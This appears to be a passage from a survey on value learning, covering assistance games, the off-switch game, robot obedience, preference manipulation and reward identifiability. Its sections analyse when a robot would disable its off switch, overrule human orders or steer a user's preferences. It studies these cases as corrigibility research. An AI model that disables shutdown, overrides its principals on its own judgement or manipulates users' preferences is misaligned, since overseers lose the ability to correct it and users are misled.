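The states S and the discount factor γ are as before. A^H and A^R are the actions open to the person and the robot, and the transition function τ(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) now depends on both. Θ is a set of possible reward parameters, and each θ in it fixes one reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. The game runs as follows:

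1. Chance picks a starting state and a θ. The person sees θ, but the robot knows only the probabilities.
2. Both players see the state, choose an action and observe what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ).
4. The state changes, and the players return to step 2.

The person and the robot both get more reward if the robot knows θ, so nobody has to tell the person to teach or program the robot to learn.

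Cooperative games in which the players know different things are usually extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state and must act on probabilities. This agent is an imaginary coordinator who gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule for what to do under each possible θ. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so 100 states and 8 reward functions make only 800 hidden states. The robot can therefore play optimally if it knows the current state and tracks the probability of each θ.

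The number of rules remains a problem, because with 4 actions and 8 reward functions the coordinator chooses among 4⁸ = 65,536 rules at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the person has full information. Its method also drops the assumption that the person is rational.

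### Why the best behaviour is not the best lesson

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ = 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour would conclude only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each:

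| Person makes | Value | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so the person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (0.446 and 0.554). An expert acting alone would have a reason to do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that behaviour that is optimal in isolation can be suboptimal when a robot is learning from it. Designers who assume that people demonstrate a task as an expert would alone should therefore expect experienced users to break that assumption.

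They also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulation. A demonstrator moved around a grid for half of the available time, then the robot started from a random position and acted on the rewards it had inferred by maximum entropy IRL. The expert demonstrator went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there. The instructive one chose the path that maximised

φ(path) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(path)‖²

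The first term is the reward collected on the path. The second is a penalty for any difference between the path's features and those the robot would expect from a person with reward parameters θ. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator gives up for clarity. On one grid with two areas of high reward, the instructive path visited both.

Across 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, the instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and to inferred rewards closer to the true ones. But the demonstrator was a program with an exact model of how the robot learned. Instructive demonstrations worked best when the robot's learning algorithm assumed a moderate amount of noise, because many reward functions predict the same path if behaviour is assumed to be perfect.

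### The off switch

In an assistance game, the robot can learn about θ from anything the person does, so it can be worthwhile for the robot to ask a question, or to wait and let the person correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to Russell's worry that a machine with a fixed objective will resist being turned off.

Their robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

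Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who makes no mistakes would allow the action only if it were good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational person in this game, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

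This depends on the person's decision being linked to U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would be worth between 0 and 2, and the robot would do better to act.

People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.1 this is 5, still much better than acting. At e = 0.4 it is 2, the same as acting, and the robot no longer has a reason to defer. The break-even point falls as the robot becomes more confident:

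| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a faultless person | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

With these payoffs, the robot defers only as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Sometimes it should not defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the robot has to rely on its own estimates. If it is 99% sure that an action is good when the evidence supports only 60%, and the person errs 10% of the time, it will act and get 2 on average, when deferring would have got it 5.

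In their own analysis, the person errs mostly when little is at stake, and the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply this probability rises with U. P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow U. The second is what the robot would lose if the same interventions happened at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models the person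 as boundedly rational and again finds that a machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot pick a plan worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

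*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the result applies only to an AI already trying to maximise a person's utility, and that building one is an unsolved problem. This is correct. The theorem gives a reason to build machines with this aim rather than a fixed objective, but it offers no protection if training produces a machine with a different aim.

### Should robots be obedient?

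A robot that knows people make mistakes may decide to overrule them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders, infers the person's preferences from them and chooses whether to obey. If its model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate of those preferences is never worse on average than blind obedience, and it is better if the person makes mistakes. But the robot gains this advantage only by disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that were the best choice.

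Overruling a person's orders can become dangerous when the robot's model of their preferences is wrong. Suppose the model describes three routes only by speed and cost, and the routes score −1, 0 and 1 on both. If the person orders the middle route, the robot overrules the order because no weights on speed and cost make that route the single best one. The person may have chosen it for the view, which the model leaves out.

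In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of them obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but eventually gained the full advantage of autonomy. Misjudging how noisy the orders were did not harm a robot that used the single best-fitting reward function, because the error only rescaled the rewards. The same error could mislead a robot that combined the orders with a prior.

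Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to notice missing features. The robot always obeys the first ten orders, and checks for each one whether a reward function fitted to that order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. If the features are complete, the two should almost always match. If they often differ, the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than an ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when they were not. The check can reveal that something is missing, but not what. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

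### Is the person teaching or merely acting?

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines a mistake that a robot can make only if it expects to be taught. The robot knows that it may use the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who is just trying to get somewhere, uses each surface half the time. A pedagogic person, who wants to teach the robot, always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

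Suppose the person now takes the pavement, and the robot initially thought it equally likely that grass was allowed or not. If the robot assumes a literal person, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. If it assumes a pedagogic person, the probability falls to 0. A robot that fails to recognise teaching draws too weak a conclusion, but one that assumes teaching when there is none can become certain of something false.

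Milli and Dragan proved that the second error is never the less costly one. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a person and a robot achieve together. H₀ is a literal person and R₀ is the robot's best response to H₀. H₁ is a pedagogic person, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the best response to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last inequalities hold because R₁ and R₀ are best responses to H₁ and H₀, and the middle one holds by the definition of H₁.

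They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or penalised. Some participants only earned points, while others also earned a bonus for what a learner gained from watching them. Those trying to teach tended to visit several safe colours and walk over them in loops. Even so, the literal robot inferred their rewards at least as accurately as the pedagogic robot did. One reason is that the pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations, this lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. Real people must therefore also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

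A more accurate model of human behaviour would not necessarily help a robot infer people's goals. Milli and Dragan construct an example with nine observations in which one model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that a second model does. Yet when the robot uses the models to infer goals, the second gives the true goals a probability of 0.148 and the first only 0.125. A model can mispredict how often people do something and still correctly identify the goal it indicates.

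Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for A and the person places a block at the side, a literal robot raises this only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, because someone who wanted B might have done the same. It therefore puts its block on top and completes B. If the person instead places a block on top, the robot places its block at the side and again completes B, so neither first move lets a person who wants A get it.

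A robot that expects teaching reasons that someone who wanted B would have made this clear by building on top, so a block at the side must mean A. These are the chances that each robot builds the right shape, if people want A 20% of the time:

| | Person teaches | Person just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

In the table, which follows Milli and Dragan's ranking, the robot that expects teaching does better overall only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fisac consider control more important. Their robot responds to what people do, so someone who learns the convention can always get the shape they want. They also prove that such a robot can solve the game in one step, with little computation, whenever each goal has its own signal that the person can give without any loss. They have not tested whether people would learn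 these signals.

### The game still needs a behavioural model

The robot needs a behavioural model π^H(a^H | s, θ) to learn θ from what the person does, as in ordinary IRL. A model of someone who teaches, answers questions and presses off switches is richer, but somebody still has to supply it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore applies here too. In the off-switch example, a robot that assumed the person's error rate was 0.9 would expect to earn 5 by doing the opposite of what the person decided. The assumption that people are right more often than wrong is sensible, but it is normative, and the robot cannot learn it by watching who presses the switch. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects to a more basic assumption, that people have a utility function at all.

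Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' solution also has both players agree on their policies beforehand, which they admit is infeasible in reality. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how a person and an assistant could learn to cooperate over many rounds, but it requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the first round. The paper proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist without this restriction, which matters for any assistant that can influence what people want.

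### From ten goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

Before 2025, researchers had solved only small assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, an assistant helps a person build a house in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, with 11 × 10 × 10 positions and ten types of block. Only the person can see the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

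A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the type of block at each position in the plan and the person's next action, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to look ahead and choose the assistant's actions. A simulated person needed 200 actions alone, 191 with help from the best version of PPO, and 158 with help from AssistanceZero.

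The simulated person was the behavioural model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight, using recordings of five people. Models that chose actions for reward alone predicted people badly and built much too fast, while models that only imitated people built too slowly. The best combined imitation with planning. They used it to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models, one to predict what a builder would do next and one to imitate an expert human helper as well:

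| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that when someone corrected it by removing one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others itself.

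This is good evidence that machines can plan well under enormous uncertainty about a goal. It is weaker evidence about human values, because the experimenters gave every participant a plan and displayed it on the screen, so there was no need to work out whether the participant really wanted the house.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats conversations with language models as assistance games, as Laidlaw and colleagues had suggested. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists several things a user might mean and estimates how likely each is. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks one only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. A model fine-tuned to ask questions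 satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, since it could often learn as much from a correction as from a reply. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned, and seemed to use the extra reasoning to polish their answers.

Other researchers train the model itself to ask clarifying questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question according to how much the reply helps predict the correct answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one assistant with patient users and another with users who may stop answering at any moment, to see whether the second learns to ask its most valuable questions first. In all three projects, the user is played by a program that knows the hidden intent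 from the start, whereas a real user may not know what they want until they have seen a first attempt.

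## The view that a complete set of human values is the wrong target

In an assistance game, the person has one reward function, knows it from the start and keeps it throughout. Some critics think that a machine should not try to learn anything so complete. Paul Christiano argues that even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour would not show a machine how to do better than that person. Other critics deny that people have a single stable reward function.

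### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano made his case in 2015, in the post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the easy problem because it leaves out every practical difficulty, and he thinks researchers have made very little headway on it. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

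1. The table predicts the person perfectly, so a machine that follows it will do exactly as well as the person and no better.
2. To do better, the machine has to depart from the table in some places and follow it in others.
3. Only a model of the person's mistakes can tell it where to depart.
4. The usual way to choose between models is to prefer the more accurate one, but accuracy does not separate the good part of someone's decisions from the bad part.
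5. Somebody therefore has to say what counts as a mistake, and nobody knows how to write that down.

Suppose a hospital manager always keeps one bed empty and always has fewer nurses on duty on Mondays. The bed may be a reserve for emergencies and the Monday rota an oversight, or Mondays may be quiet and she may have forgotten about the bed. A machine meant to run the ward better than she does must keep one habit and drop the other, but the table lists both in the same way, so it does not show which to keep.

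"The error model isn't an afterthought", Christiano writes. Most IRL methods treat it as one, assuming that people choose well apart from some random noise. He argues that human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. Any principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a machine to pursue on their behalf. He expects a full description of human mistakes to be at least as hard to write as one of human behaviour.

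Armstrong and Mindermann later proved a similar result formally. Christiano's argument is less formal, and it holds only while nobody has a good enough theory of people's mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest a candidate, called resource rationality, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). It treats apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and brainpower. Habits, for instance, save people the effort of planning. A machine with this theory would not need a list of every bias, because it could work out which shortcuts people short of time and brainpower would take. It would also give more weight to decisions that someone had thought about for longer.

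This is more informative than random noise, and it gives a reason to prefer the sensible reading of a person to its reverse. But it assumes that longer thought brings people closer to what they really want. That seems right for the hospital rota but less so for someone who has spent months planning revenge.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Christiano's problem is most serious for a machine that has to outdo people at everything. In another 2015 post, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he distinguishes two things researchers might mean by a machine that learns what someone wants.

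Ambitious value learning tries to teach a machine what a person wants over the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, the machine could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. It might spend years on projects the person would never have chosen, because it estimates that these serve the person's real aims better. Narrow value learning covers the smaller goals someone is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones. The machine corrects only the kind of error the person would recognise as an error.

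Rohin Shah, who later led the experiments on learning human biases, took up the distinction in 2018. His post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the ambitious version as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour, which a machine could then maximise to make the world better for people than they could make it themselves. He grants it unlimited computing power and data, including experiments that put people in simulated worlds with false memories of their lives. Even so, he considers it difficult and probably the wrong aim. (Shah uses "narrow" more loosely than Christiano, for any method that produces the desired behaviour in a limited domain, including plain imitation.)

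One commenter on Shah's post suggested a way to make the ambitious version work. The machine would first learn how people want to work out their values, perhaps in a safe place with time to think and talk. It would then infer their utility function only from lives that went that way. Shah pointed out that this is a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter agreed that people are almost certainly wrong about that too. Shah still thought the result might be close enough for a great future.

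The narrow aim gives up a lot. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* concedes that people will eventually want plans far better than their own, made in ways they would never have thought of. It is not clear that a machine that only fixes recognisable errors could provide such plans. The narrow aim also leaves open which creatures matter morally and how large future populations should be.

Christiano nevertheless thinks the narrow aim could achieve more than it seems to. Some of people's smaller goals are very general, such as staying in control of their machines, gaining resources and better understanding what they want. A machine could pursue these using all its abilities and leave the large questions to its users. It could also help people deliberate by catching errors in their reasoning, without knowing what conclusion they should reach. People with good assistants might also make sophisticated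 plans of their own.

All of this depends on the machine understanding ideas like "meaningful control" well. That is a smaller task than learning all human values, but it is important to get right, because a machine with a slightly wrong idea of control could gather resources that its users only appeared to control.

### A choice that no reward function fits

A single reward function puts all outcomes on one scale. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone has to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. They may think neither option is better without thinking the two are equally good. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

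To see why a gap causes trouble, suppose Ana answers many questions about such a move, where the options are staying, emigrating, and emigrating with an extra 1,000 euros. The last column shows Boltzmann rationality's prediction for the third question if the reward function fits her answers to the first two.

| Ana's options | Her choices | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Emigrate with the money, or without it | With the money, 99% | – |
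| Stay, or emigrate without the money | Stay, 50% | – |
| Stay, or emigrate with the money | Stay, 50% | Stay, 1% |

With β = 1, the first row means the money adds about 4.6 to the value of emigrating, since e^4.6 is about 99. The second row means staying and emigrating without the money have the same value. Emigrating with the money should therefore be worth about 4.6 more than staying, and Ana should choose it 99% of the time. No set of values for the three options fits all her answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which real people also showed incomplete preferences.

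A defender of reward functions could reply that Ana has a definite preference but chooses erratically when the options are so different. If β can vary with the question, one reward function fits all her answers. The reply is fair, but it assumes that the gap is a mistake, and the two readings call for different behaviour. If Ana has a hidden preference, a helpful machine should find it and steer her towards the country she prefers, but if she has none, the same steering would push her into a life she had not chosen.

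Engineers can represent gaps in a person's preferences by giving each outcome several scores, such as one for freedom and one for security, and leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked. Spizzirri objects in *The Specification Trap* that this only postpones the problem, because when the machine acts it must still weigh the scores, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. He thinks asking about every decision would be impractical. But the machine only needs to ask about pairs it cannot rank, and a person who is going to emigrate would presumably expect to be asked.

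### Preferences that form and change

Ana may have no answer because she has never had to work one out. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct their preferences when they need them, out of reasons and values such as honesty, health or beauty, so preferences are not basic facts about a person. In their model, a person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs those judgements against each other as far as they can, and finally acts on the result. The weighing depends on the situation, so an observer who knows only the result will find it hard to predict what the person would want in a new situation.

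The result also depends on when the person does the weighing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention Daniel Kahneman's finding that people's stated preferences about an experience depend on when they are asked, and the argument of Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. People also change some preferences deliberately, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better.

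Such changes reach people's deepest aims too. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* thought he would have different values if he had read the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer, rather than after. This undermines the experiments with false memories, since someone with a different past would have different values. Shah suggested starting from people as they are now, with their real memories. But he accepted that if values depend this much on experience, the whole project of finding someone's true utility function is in trouble.

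One common answer is that the machine should serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This works when someone changes their mind because they have learned something. A man with a nut allergy who unknowingly orders a dish containing nuts would want the machine to act on his allergy. It works less well when neither the earlier nor the later preference is better informed. For example, someone who takes up a religion at forty may know the same facts as before.

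### When the machine can change the person

Changing preferences become a safety problem when the machine can cause the changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. They add a set Θ of cognitive states, each with its own reward function R_θ, and the machine's actions can move the person from one state to another:

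τ(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In an assistance game, the person's preferences, θ, are fixed and hidden from the machine. When different versions of the same person want different things, the machine may not be able to work out what to do even with perfect information about θ.

In their example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he recovers. In his natural state Bob gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown the material. As a conspiracy theorist he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown more. Over three steps, starting from his natural state, the totals depend on whose judgement counts:

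| Whose judgement counts | Always leave him alone | Always show him more |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at each moment | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

A machine that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they count each click as the user makes it.

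Going by Bob's initial judgement doesn't solve the problem if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, because the machine will then keep him one and pull him back if he ever recovers. This approach can also make people miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his initial ambition will persuade him to become a poet and keep him in that life.

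Making the machine short-sighted does not reliably help either. Some kinds of influence take time to produce results, so a short horizon removes the incentive for them. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately and erodes trust later, so a short-sighted machine will favour it when a far-sighted one may not.

Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue that Bob's reward functions alone can't settle what the machine should do. It keeps all the numbers from Bob's case but changes the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and the machine can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand but is glad of it once she has more energy. Many people who would protect Bob from the machine would want it to nudge Diana. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can treat them differently.

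Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either allows objectionable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows only policies that every version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it also prevents the system from getting Diana off the couch.

These toy examples use invented numbers, assume that the scores of Bob's different selves can be compared on a single scale, and cannot show how often real systems face such conflicts. But they do show that full knowledge of a person's reward functions would not be enough, so better inference alone would not solve the problem.

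### Rewards over whole histories

A single reward function can still account for changing preferences if it depends on everything that has happened so far. Carroll and colleagues prove this for any rule U that scores complete histories, including how the person's preferences changed along the way. They build an ordinary decision process in which each state records the whole past and the reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it equals U. The best policies in this process are the same as those under U. One reward function can therefore express any compromise between Bob's earlier and later preferences.

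But the proof only gives a convenient way to write a compromise down as a reward. The designer has to choose the compromise first.

When the same freedom is used to explain behaviour, the idea of a reward function becomes nearly empty. It again allows functions like the one under which a driver who missed her motorway exit had the goal of missing it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches on the ground, and by this standard even that creature is maximising a utility function. Such a function fits Ana's answers perfectly but gives a machine no information about how to help her.

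Some dependence on history is sensible. Keeping a promise matters only because of what someone said earlier, so an ordinary reward function cannot reward it unless the state includes a record of the promise. AI Impacts also gives the example of air travel. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone where they started but poorer. A round trip by air fits this description, but the passenger doesn't mind because they cared about the journey.

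This defence therefore needs limits on which histories people may plausibly care about, and behaviour does not supply them. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah offers a more careful version, which ranks every possible sequence of actions and then chooses a utility function that makes the best sequence optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. A commenter replies that the ranking would involve many difficult judgement calls, with no agreed standard for getting them right. Shah's version answers the objection that a true utility function cannot exist, but the machine would still have to learn the ranking from somebody.

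### Uncertainty and updating

Russell proposes that the machine remain uncertain about the reward function. This helps when there is a fact to discover about which function is right, but in Bob's case there isn't one. Suppose the machine gives each of his two reward functions a probability of one half. Leaving him alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 per step, and showing him conspiracy theories is worth −0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 0, so the machine would choose to influence him. By watching Bob for years, it could learn exactly which state he is in, but not which of his selves to obey. The probabilities are weights that the designer chose to put on the two selves.

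Spizzirri objects that a person may not have a utility function at all, and uncertainty about which one they have does not answer that objection either. His wider argument combines three problems: facts about behaviour do not settle what anyone ought to do, some values have no common measure, and a powerful machine changes the world for which its designers wrote down its values. He calls this combination the specification trap and argues that the known remedies interfere with each other. For example, keeping several separate scores helps with conflicting values, but the machine's influence can change what the scores mean.

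His best illustration is an assistant whose designers train it to ask for approval before it does anything important. As it becomes part of people's lives, they come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets approval every time, but it is unclear whether this is consent in the sense the designers meant, and they had no reason to consider that question when they wrote the rule. Christiano's "meaningful control" could fail in the same way.

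Spizzirri accepts that continually updating the machine's values is the right direction, but says that present methods replace "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Between updates, the machine still optimises a fixed target. He wants machines whose values, and the concepts used to express them, develop through continuing interaction with people.

This alternative is hard to judge because he leaves its design to later papers and calls its feasibility an open question. He also admits that he has not proved that every fixed specification must fail. A snapshot may be good enough if updates come quickly compared with the changes the machine causes, so whether it is depends largely on how powerful and independent the machine is.

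### Good enough for small tasks

The critics agree that rough inference can be adequate for limited jobs. Christiano thinks that a simple error model can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for tools that people supervise from outside. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that people buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single scale can represent their preferences. If the machine gets such a trade-off slightly wrong, it does little harm.

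Combining many such tasks is harder. Suppose an assistant has a separate reward function for each kind of request and maximises the total. It gets 9 for each easy request and 5 for each hard one. Over 100 requests, it can gain up to 400 by persuading its user to ask only for easy things. Even if each reward function is accurate, maximising the sum gives the assistant a reason to influence what its user asks for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a machine that ranks outcomes only within a given schedule of requests and has no preference between schedules. They say it is still unclear how to build one at scale.

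They also propose that a machine should instead aim to follow the standards that suit its role, which for a general assistant are those of a good assistant. It would still infer what its user wants, but would use that information to do its job well. It would explain both countries to Ana and leave the decision to her. It would refuse to help a user who wanted to hurt someone, even if it had inferred that wish accurately.

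This removes the need for a complete reward function, but not for judgements about people's mistakes. On this account, a good assistant lets people's values grow without manipulating them, so it has to tell growth from manipulation, which is the difference between Diana and Bob. Carroll and colleagues have no general rule for this either, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help each other acceptably without one.

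## Does a reward learned in one setting hold in another?

Suppose a person does have one stable reward function, and an observer knows exactly how it turns into behaviour, random mistakes included, and has watched long enough to know the person's complete policy. Several reward functions will usually still fit that policy equally well, a problem researchers call partial identifiability. The differences between these functions may not matter in the setting where the observer watched the person, but they can matter a great deal in another. A machine that acts on someone's behalf will often be in a different setting. It may move to a new town with its owner, or have abilities its owner lacks, so that its actions lead to different results.

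### Two changes that behaviour cannot show

The first change to a reward function that leaves behaviour alone is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ assigns a number to every state. At each step, the agent's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole sequence of steps, these changes cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't affect it.

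In the earlier soup example, cooking (−1) and the next day's dinner (2) had a combined value of 0.8 at γ = 0.9. If having soup in the fridge has a potential of 10 and all other states have 0, the reward for cooking becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the reward for the dinner becomes 2 − 10 = −8. Cooking still has a value of 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8. Under the new reward function, this person loves cooking and hates the dinner, but they behave exactly as before.

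The second change moves reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose a bakery sells a surprise bag that contains either a jam pastry or a cheese one, with equal chances. Someone who values jam at 2 and cheese at 0 expects 1 from the bag, and so does someone with the opposite tastes. Since the behavioural models use only expected rewards, both people buy the bag equally often. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. It covers any change from R to R′ that satisfies

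Σ_s′ τ(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ_s′ τ(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

for every state and action. Rewards for results that never happen can therefore take any value at all.

Skalse and Abate proved that these two changes, alone or combined, are the only ones that preserve a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β or a maximal causal entropy policy with a known α. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider rewards that depend only on the state and the action. With 20 states and 5 actions in each, there are 100 such rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 80 independent numbers. That leaves 20 unknowns, one per state, which matches the number left free by potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result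 from finite to continuous states and actions.

### What the behaviour does settle

The remaining ambiguity about the reward function is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy policy therefore determines the ranking of all policies in the environment where the observer saw it, so a machine that stays in that environment can pursue any reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

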